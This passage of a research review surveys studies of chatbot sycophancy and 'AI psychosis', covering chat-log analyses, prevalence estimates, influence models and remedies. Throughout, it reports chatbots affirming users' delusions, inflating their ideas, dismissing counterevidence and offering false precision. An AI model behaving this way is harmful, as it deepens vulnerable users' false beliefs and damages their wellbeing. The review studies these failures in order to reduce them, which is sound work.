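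Some clinical accounts fall between echo and feedback. Hudon and Stip (2025) describe chatbots as "contextual modifiers" that shape how psychotic experiences begin or what form they take. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* treats it as equally plausible that people with an existing vulnerability turn to intensive chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who fits this middle view. He had talked to a chatbot at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience, and it reframed his symptoms as a spiritual awakening enhanced by AI, which became a considerable part of his delusions. The drug may well have started the episode, which the chatbot then interpreted for him.

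In all of these accounts, chatbots agree with users, restate their ideas and elaborate on them. The accounts differ on what the user would have come to believe if the chatbot had replied differently.

### What chatbots add in real conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined what chatbots contributed in the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

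The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message, reading the three previous messages for context. Five of the codes cover forms of sycophancy:

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Labels that most human raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
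| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarized what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed that others admired the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Dismissed counterevidence | 2.7% | No labels in the sample |

The shares are averages of each participant's rate, so that the heaviest users don't dominate the results. One person's logs contain 31 percent of all the messages. A message can have several codes. The last column comes from a check in which three people judged 20 messages for each code. Moore and colleagues call summaries the most common form of sycophancy in their main text, but affirmation is much more common in their appendix figures, which are used here.

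Affirmation combines agreement and validation. The summaries count as restatement because the code excludes replies that add much to what the user said. Ascribing grand significance is partly praise, but it is also elaboration, because telling someone that their idea will change physics adds an implication they may not have thought of.

The human check suggests that some of these rates are far too high. If raters accepted the same proportion of labels in the full logs, grand significance and summaries would each appear in about 12 percent of the chatbots' messages, while affirmation would still appear in more than half. The check covered too few messages to give more than a rough idea of the error. Raters also found grand significance hard to judge, and the three never all saw it in the same message.

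Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased a user's remark and then extrapolated from it. One user recalled discussing whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore this further, calling it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy." The reply includes no reason to think that stillness is related to sentience. It presents a passing thought as a possible discovery, which gives the user a reason to keep working on it.

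None of the 28 codes specifically covers new reasons or facts, so the coding doesn't measure how often chatbots elaborated on users' beliefs overall, but the researchers' case summaries include examples. One person concluded from the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot came up with a "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two developed together. In both cases the chatbot supplied part of the belief rather than only echoing the user. The echo account could still be right that these people would have arrived at some other delusion without the chatbot.

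In other logs, more of the material came from the user. One participant created a new form of mysticism while writing stories about the cosmos, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified it with a being from the texts.

Rationalization of counterevidence was rare by comparison, at 2.7 percent of chatbot messages. But a chatbot can dismiss evidence only when someone has raised it, and this rate doesn't measure how often chatbots dismissed evidence when it was raised. Sixteen of the 19 participants had at least five messages with this code in their logs. The 2.7 percent figure is the least certain in the table because the human check included no clear example of such a dismissal.

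Rationalization could matter more than you would expect from its frequency, because it comes when a user might have changed their mind. In one log, a test of the user's idea for factoring numbers produced no factor. The chatbot replied that this did not make the idea wrong and that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". Another participant brought up articles and acquaintances' opinions that counted against the chatbot being sentient, and the chatbot dismissed them. A chatbot that only echoed its user would have repeated the doubts. But the participant may have presented the articles hoping the chatbot would refute them.

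### How often this happens in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a far broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate and summarize the conversations. One rating, from none to severe, measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's view of reality. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or provided fabricated information.

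Severe cases made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, the user's words or actions suggested that they had adopted a distorted belief. The researchers think the true rate is higher, because people may act on a false belief without returning to tell the chatbot. Even at 0.076 percent, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 severe cases a day.

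Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality. The next most common was false precision, in which the model gives a more exact answer than anyone could know. For example, it might tell a user that there is an 87 percent chance their colleague is lying. Outright fabrication was rare.

Elaboration may still have been important, because the category of validation includes some of it. In one group of conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches, social media activity and coincidences of timing as evidence of organized persecution. The glitches may have been real, and the users may have mentioned them first, but Claude added the claim that they were proof.

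Users often sought the distortion. Most commonly, they asked for validation, received it and built on it. They rarely tested the belief against reality. Some asked "am I crazy?" and took each confirmation as proof. In most of the groups of conversations Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion grew over the conversation.

When users asked for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner had treated them badly, the conversations were more likely to stay at the same level. A chatbot has less to add to a quarrel than to a theory about surveillance, which can keep expanding to include new people and events.

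Neither pattern shows whether the user or Claude was driving the belief. Users would be expected to ask for confirmation, receive it and go further if Claude's answers made them more certain, but also if they had already made up their minds and wanted someone to agree with them. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user from one day to the next. They also warn that the automated summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

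In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. Those people often regretted what they had done, whereas someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to rate the conversation poorly. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a correction.

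### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to nearly all the messages that Moore and colleagues had coded, to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. The chatbots had endorsed a delusion in 28.6 percent of their messages and the users in 15.3 percent of theirs. The order of the messages is better evidence of who was leading than these totals, because a chatbot could endorse more delusions than the user while always following the user's lead.

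The statistical model has four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker to their own later messages.

1. A language model labels each message as endorsing a delusion or not.
2. Each endorsement adds one unit of influence to two paths, one leading to the same speaker's later messages and one to the other speaker's.
3. The influence on a path shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the speaker it affects sends a message.
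4. The influence that remains, multiplied by the strength of the path, raises the log-odds that the speaker's next message endorses a delusion.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding to them multiplies the odds. For a message from the user, the equation is:

log-odds = baseline + (strength of chatbot-to-user path × remaining influence of the chatbot's endorsements) + (strength of user-to-user path × remaining influence of the user's own endorsements)

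The equation for the chatbot has the same form. Mehta and colleagues estimated the strengths and decay rates that best fit the logs, and let the baselines and strengths vary by person.

| Path | Strength | Half-life, in messages | Odds after one endorsement: next message | Odds after one endorsement: third message | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 | 0.24 |
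| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | 0.38 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

The half-life is the number of messages the affected speaker sends before the influence falls by half. The two odds columns follow from the strengths and half-lives, and the last column is in log-odds.

When the user endorses the delusion once, the odds that the chatbot's next reply endorses it rise by a factor of 3.5, the largest of the four immediate effects. The strength of 5.68 describes the user's influence before it fades, and more than three quarters of it is gone by that next reply. By the third reply, the influence has almost disappeared.

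Mehta and colleagues conclude that chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users than users have on chatbots. Both influences fade quickly, though, with half-lives of less than one message. A chatbot therefore has to keep endorsing the delusion to have a lasting effect through this path.

According to the estimates, chatbots tend to keep endorsing a delusion because their own earlier messages influence them for longer. A chatbot with average values has a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion if neither side has done so yet. One endorsement by the user raises the chance for the next reply to 21 percent. After the chatbot has endorsed the delusion in five messages in a row, the chance that it does so again is about 60 percent, even if the user never has.

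This path also had the largest accumulated influence, adding an average of 1.09 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about three. The other three paths multiplied the odds by between 1.3 and 1.5, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because the user gives it a push and it then keeps the delusion going.

A chatbot produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so an early mistake can shape everything after it. A chatbot that stays consistent with those replies might go on defending a delusion even after the user begins to doubt it. Sycophancy alone would not explain that, because a purely sycophantic chatbot would drop the delusion as soon as the user's doubts began. The simulated chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' study responded only to the user's latest opinion, so it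 had no tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

The chatbot's estimated effect on the user is smaller. An average user has a 5 percent chance of endorsing a delusion at the start of a conversation. If the chatbot endorsed it in every message and the user never had, that chance would rise to about 11 percent. If the user had endorsed it in a long run of messages, the chance would be about 50 percent without the chatbot's support and 72 percent with it. By these estimates, users do much to sustain their own delusions, and the chatbot's support has the most effect once users have started endorsing them.

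### Testing the echo account

Mehta and colleagues then refitted the statistical model without any influence of the chatbot on the user. In this one-way version, the user can still influence the chatbot, and each speaker can still influence their own later messages. It is a mathematical form of the echo account.

The version with all four paths fitted significantly better. Its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a statistical model gives to the data, was −128,699, compared with −130,193 without the path. Twice the difference, about 2,988, is far more than chance would produce if the path had no effect (*p* < .001). But the log-likelihood improved by only about 1 percent, and with more than 180,000 user messages, even a modest influence will easily be statistically significant.

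The result means that adding the chatbot's messages to the user's own earlier messages improves predictions of what the user will write next. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not prove cause. A falling barometer, for example, helps predict a storm without causing it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that such a pattern is necessary for influence but not enough to establish it.

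In these conversations, a belief the user hasn't stated could influence both the chatbot's reply and the user's next message. Suppose the woman who hoped to reach her brother had asked, "What would he want me to do next?" The question may not count as endorsing a delusion, but it invites a reply that does. If her next message endorsed it too, the chatbot would appear to have led her, although she may have believed it before she asked. Lack of sleep, a manic episode or a change of topic could also affect several messages in a row from both sides.

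Errors in the labels could also make the chatbot seem more influential than it was. In a check against human raters, the labeling model caught 80 percent of the user messages that endorsed a delusion, and a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms. When it misses an endorsement, the chatbot's reply may still reveal what the user meant and so help predict the user's next message. The labeling model also read the three messages before the one it was labeling, so a mystical reply from the chatbot could make an ambiguous answer from the user look like an endorsement.

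The chatbot's influence on itself calls for the same caution. One user in the logs pasted a ritual message describing the chatbot's personality into one conversation after another. The replies would resemble each other because the user had asked for that personality. The statistical model could attribute this resemblance to the chatbot unless the pasted message itself counted as endorsing a delusion.

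Other simplifications could hide influence. The statistical model resets every path to zero when a new conversation begins, although users' beliefs carry over. If a user thinks about a chatbot's reply overnight and returns more convinced, the calculation would miss that effect, along with much of what users do to sustain their own beliefs between conversations. Mehta and colleagues also did not examine what happened after a chatbot refused to go along with a delusion or corrected it.

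The labels also don't measure belief strength. Someone who is 60 percent sure of a delusion and someone who is 99 percent sure can write the same sentence. If a user endorses a delusion more often, they may have become surer of it, or they may just be talking about it more. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots could increase both conviction and preoccupation, which help distinguish clinical delusions from the odd beliefs that many people hold. Their data are better evidence of increased preoccupation than of increased conviction.

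Despite these problems, the strict echo account, on which replies make no difference, now looks unlikely. In a randomized experiment by Costello and colleagues, talking to a chatbot changed people's beliefs within minutes, so a chatbot's arguments can affect what a person believes. The size of that effect in someone who is becoming delusional is much less certain.

### Who is in the logs

The logs came from people who already thought a chatbot had harmed them. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and journalists referred others. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that did not appear to contain delusions. Because the sample includes only cases that had gone wrong, it can be used to study how spirals unfold but not to estimate how often they occur.

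The way people volunteered may also favor the feedback account. The echo account is most likely to be true of people who became delusional while using a chatbot but blamed an illness or a drug, and they had little reason to join the support group or donate their logs.

Nineteen people are too few to show who is most at risk, and only four gave any information about their age or gender. The researchers generally had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. Some logs covered only part of a person's chatbot use, and none recorded what the person read elsewhere or heard from friends. GPT-4o accounts for most of the chats in which the model is known, so the strengths and half-lives may not apply to newer chatbots.

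Mehta and colleagues also studied the same people as Moore and colleagues, so their paper does not independently confirm the earlier one. There is little other evidence to compare the two papers with. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* that earlier evidence was mainly case reports, viewpoints and simulations.

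Some users must have told a chatbot that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, heard that it was a work of genius, and lost interest within days. These users never appear in such collections, but they may be the most informative. Without their logs, researchers cannot tell whether chatbots treated the 19 users differently or whether the 19 responded differently to the same treatment.

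## Whether users notice the effect, and what reduces it

Some people a chatbot has called a genius may lose interest because they realize it praises everyone. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined how users reach that conclusion. They searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

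### How users detect sycophancy

Many of these users pointed to flattery, such as replies that opened with "Perfect" or praised an ordinary question. Others tested ChatGPT deliberately, including one who gave it weak startup ideas and saw it support all of them. Some compared its answers with those of another chatbot or a search engine, and some noticed that it reversed its position when they rephrased the question.

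Users can catch flattery more easily than elaboration with these methods. Flattery is visible in the reply, but to catch a one-sided explanation, a user has to know what it leaves out. The startup founder already knew that the ideas were weak, but someone who mistakenly believes that skipping breakfast causes their headaches doesn't know the idea is wrong, so they have no reason to test the model with it. The forum posts also can't show how often users notice sycophancy, because people who never notice it don't post about it.

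In experiments, people can tell that a chatbot is agreeable without concluding that it is biased. Participants in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues rated how much their chatbot validated and challenged them, and the ratings reflected the instructions each chatbot had received. But in the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, people described the approving model as objective about as often as the critical one.

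People seem to be more suspicious of an AI when it disagrees with them. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments on how people respond to AI recommendations. When events matched their expectations, people tended to dismiss an AI's contradictory suggestions and often assumed it was malfunctioning. If users treat chatbots the same way, they will look for errors mainly in replies that challenge their beliefs.

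A user who suspects sycophancy can test for it by describing the same quarrel again from the other person's side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* includes a test of this kind, with 1,591 pairs of opposing accounts. The default GPT-5.4-mini cleared both people of blame in 24.6 percent of the pairs. That share fell to 19.4 percent when the model was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and rose to 62.7 percent when it was instructed to agree and validate. The test would therefore expose the default model in about a quarter of quarrels, but it would miss a model that reaches the same verdict both times and gives reasons that flatter whoever is asking.

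### Whether users want more agreement

Studies of what users prefer seem to conflict, but they compare different chatbots.

| Study | Chatbots compared | Which one people favored |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving, critical | Approving |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Approving, neutral, challenging | Approving |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Default, objective, two more sycophantic versions | Any of the others over the objective one |
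| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default, more sycophantic | Default, by a small margin |

Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reports that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people had more confidence in an AI that affirmed them than in one that told them they might be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o on a personal problem and choose one to continue with. The approving version received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

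In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 Americans discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. People rated it about 0.6 points lower than the default for satisfaction and 0.5 points lower for trust, on five-point scales. The two versions that were more sycophantic than the default scored no higher than it on satisfaction, trust or respect.

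These results are consistent with each other if people dislike a chatbot that challenges them but gain little from more agreement than usual. The default GPT-5.4-mini already sided with the user's stated view in 72 to 80 percent of cases on three tests where a neutral model would do so in about 50 percent. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral chatbot's replies, so their participants were choosing between approval and less approval than they would ordinarily get.

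People may also want warmth more than confirmation of their beliefs. Participants who chose the approving chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The instructions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* changed both the chatbot's manner and how readily it agreed, so the objective version may have received low ratings because of its manner. If so, a developer could make a chatbot disagree more often without losing users' approval.

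Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which excessive agreement combined with a very friendly manner lowered trust because people found it insincere. Users' reactions also depend on the setting. Forum users dealing with trauma or isolation often sought affirmation, whereas people with strong conspiracy beliefs responded well to news chatbots that gave balanced viewpoints, according to Dolan's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (2026).

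The objective version may also have weakened some people's beliefs. Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 percent with the default. Opinions moved away from the neutral point in 19 percent of discussions, compared with 28 percent with the default. But the overall difference in how often confidence fell was just short of significant after correction for multiple tests, and the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence also fell more often with the most sycophantic version (9.7 percent of discussions) than with the default, so how often it fell did not depend simply on how much the model agreed with people.

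Users may see little benefit from an objective chatbot in everyday work. In a second experiment, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the same four chatbot versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly.

### Which part of a reply each remedy changes

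Few remedies act on every element of a reply, and researchers have tested several of them only on what models write.

| Remedy | What it is meant to reduce | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be objective | Agreement and validation | People and model output |
| Rewording the user's claim as a question | Agreement and validation | Model output |
| Grounding answers in reference material | Agreement | Model output |
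| Giving the model a score for delusional language | Agreement and elaboration | Simulated users |
| Instruction to use only true claims | False elaboration | People |
| Correction after the conversation | Belief that elaboration has already raised | People |
| Matching wording to the model's own certainty | Confident framing | People |
| Warning that the chatbot may be sycophantic | Trust in the reply, which stays the same | People |

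The instruction to use only true claims and the correction both reduced the chatbot's effect on belief in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, but a general warning about sycophancy had no clear effect. Labels that identify a message as AI-generated don't show readers what its argument leaves out, and Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that they don't make the message less persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025).

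Researchers have given the least attention to remedies for confident framing. Steyvers and colleagues studied matched wording only with quiz answers, not with people's own beliefs. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment with 304 people that varied the detail and confidence of AI replies. It measured separately whether people switched sides and whether their conviction shifted. Researchers could use these two measures to test matched wording on people's own beliefs.

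### Turning a claim into a question

A model can't easily fit its answer to a user's belief when the prompt gives no sign of that belief. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this idea in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into ten statements. For example, "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" became a plain claim, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), with third-person and negative versions.

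GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet then scored every reply for excessive agreement, flattery, avoidance of disagreement, alignment with the user's preferences and validation seeking. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and scores rose as the user expressed more certainty.

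The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. First, they told the model not to be sycophantic. Second, they had it restate the claim as a question and then answer it. Third, they had a separate model write the question and showed the answering model only that question.

| Method | Estimated sycophancy | Reduction in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
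| None | 1.13 | – |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | ÷ 1.9 |
| Same model rewrites the claim | 0.16 | ÷ 2.6 |
| Separate model rewrites the claim | −0.55 | ÷ 5.4 |

The estimates are in log-odds, so the last column is the exponential of their differences, for example e^(1.13 − 0.51) ≈ 1.9. Rewriting probably worked best with a separate model because the answering model never saw the words "I believe". Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than that, and less than the plain instruction. Users who present their own view as someone else's may therefore gain little.

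Asking a question instead of stating a view is not enough to prevent the effect if the user's preference is still visible. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the same question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

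Sounding unsure doesn't reliably reduce the effect either. Dubois and colleagues found less sycophancy when users expressed less certainty, but Parikh found that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". That gap arises partly because a model can agree that either name might be better. The gap was still about 21 points with "I should go with Luna", where that reading is less likely. The two studies also measured different things, since Parikh's models could answer only yes or no.

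Neither study shows whether a reworded question reduces elaboration. Dubois and colleagues did not score replies for one-sided facts, and the one-word replies in Parikh's study could not contain any. Dubois and colleagues' prompt asks for a question without pronouns, so a user's theory about their own headaches would become "Does skipping breakfast cause headaches?" The model could correctly answer that it sometimes does and explain how blood sugar falls. This reply would not flatter the user, but they might still take it as support for the theory about their own case. A question still contains the user's hypothesis, so a model may also affirm it, as in Batista and Griffiths's example about the length of movies.

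The benefit may depend on the subject as well. Dubois and colleagues tested single messages on questions without a correct answer, and they warn that the effect may differ in long conversations or where facts matter. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 500 medical questions, found that grounding, which usually means giving a model reference material to answer from, reduced sycophancy in both single messages and longer exchanges. But sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. Models gave in on 16.6 percent of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, a category close to a theory about what causes headaches, and on 1.8 to 5.5 percent of questions in the other categories.

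### A score for delusion-related language

Rewording helps with a single message, but in a long conversation the user's belief may be clear from their earlier messages. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for this by giving the chatbot a running estimate of how delusional the user sounded.

The researchers simulated users based on posts by 1,166 Reddit users who had written at least 100 times in communities about paranoia, hallucinations or feelings of unreality. For each person, GPT-5-nano read five posts and wrote short messages in the same style. A much larger comparison group came mainly from communities about subjects such as cooking and engineering. The simulated users then talked to GPT-5 or to small Llama and Qwen models.

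To build the score, the researchers collected 1,500 posts from each kind of community and converted every post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They trained a statistical classifier on three quarters of the posts to tell the two kinds apart. For a new message, the classifier estimates the probability that the message contains delusion-related language. It correctly classified 93 percent of the remaining posts and matched human judgments of messages 76 percent of the time.

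| Chatbot | Comparison users | Users from the delusion-related communities | The same users, when the chatbot saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.013 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama | −0.014 | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.017 |

The figures are average changes in the score per turn. The published examples contain 17 messages from each side, so if a turn means one user message, the score rose by about 0.3 over a conversation with the ordinary chatbots. The remedy was to add the score of the user's latest message to the prompt, with an instruction to respond accordingly.

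In one example, a simulated user imagines running a café that feels more real than their own life. Without seeing the user's scores, GPT-5 called the café's name "inevitable" and later agreed that the café seemed like a memory rather than a fantasy. The user's score rose from 0.42 to 0.90. When GPT-5 saw the scores, it explained that an idea can feel more certain when it keeps coming back, and the score fell to 0.21. In another example, a user thinks a website's moderators are targeting them. Without the score, the chatbot said that moderators do sometimes monitor accounts and asked whether the user had noticed other patterns. When it saw the score, it said it could not confirm the moderators' intentions and offered to explain how moderation works.

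In these examples, the chatbot elaborated less, as well as agreeing less, when it was given the score. The ordinary reply about moderators gave the user a true fact that fitted the suspicion and a reason to look for more. But the researchers measured only the user's language, so they can't say which change in the replies mattered. They also didn't test a false or constant score, and the words "delusion score" might make a chatbot cautious whatever number follows them.

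The score is also a rough measure of delusion. The model behind it was trained to separate communities, so the score partly reflects what people are talking about. A comparison user's remark that someone "got himself a fat paycheck" scored 0.45, slightly more than the first message about the café. Later in the café conversation, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.48, then rose to 0.81, over three consecutive messages, although the user had not begun to doubt their belief about the café. A chatbot that relied on these scores might treat ordinary users as unwell or miss a mistaken belief that sounds sensible, such as the one about breakfast.

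The reduction seems more robust than the rise. In the main analysis, the researchers matched the two groups on how much they posted, how they wrote and what they wrote about. When they repeated the analysis without matching, the rise with GPT-5 disappeared (−0.001 per turn) and the rise with Qwen shrank to 0.004. The score still fell with all three chatbots when the chatbots could see it. However, a language model that imitates a user may follow a chatbot's lead more readily than a person with a delusion would. Shimgekar and colleagues describe the conversations as stress tests and say that a lower score is not evidence of a weaker delusion.

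### What developers have changed

Parikh notes that one laboratory has documented a change in its training objective since OpenAI's overly agreeable GPT-4o update. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Anthropic's analysis of how people ask Claude for personal guidance found that sycophancy occurs most often in relationship advice, and gave evidence that users can push a model towards validation. They doubt that letting users choose a chatbot's style would help, since most of their participants chose the approving one.

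Newer models appear less sycophantic. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, the odds of a higher sycophancy score were nearly five times as great for GPT-4o as for GPT-5. But the choice of grader mattered almost as much, since the odds were about four times as great when Sonnet did the scoring as when GPT-5 did.

In Parikh's test, which needs no grader, the oldest models in five of six families agreed at least as often when the user added "right?" as when the user asked neutrally. The newest models in those families agreed less often when the user added "right?". Four open training pipelines, whose intermediate models are public, showed no such drop in agreement at any stage. Parikh thinks this is consistent with a training step at the large laboratories that the open pipelines lack.

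The models resist only some wordings, though. Compared with a neutral question, "right?" lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement by 28 points, but "I've settled on it" raised it by 48. Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 points with "right?" and rose by 14 with "maybe?". Parikh warns that if developers trained their models on requests like the ones in a test, the models could pass it and still defer to a user who sounds unsure.
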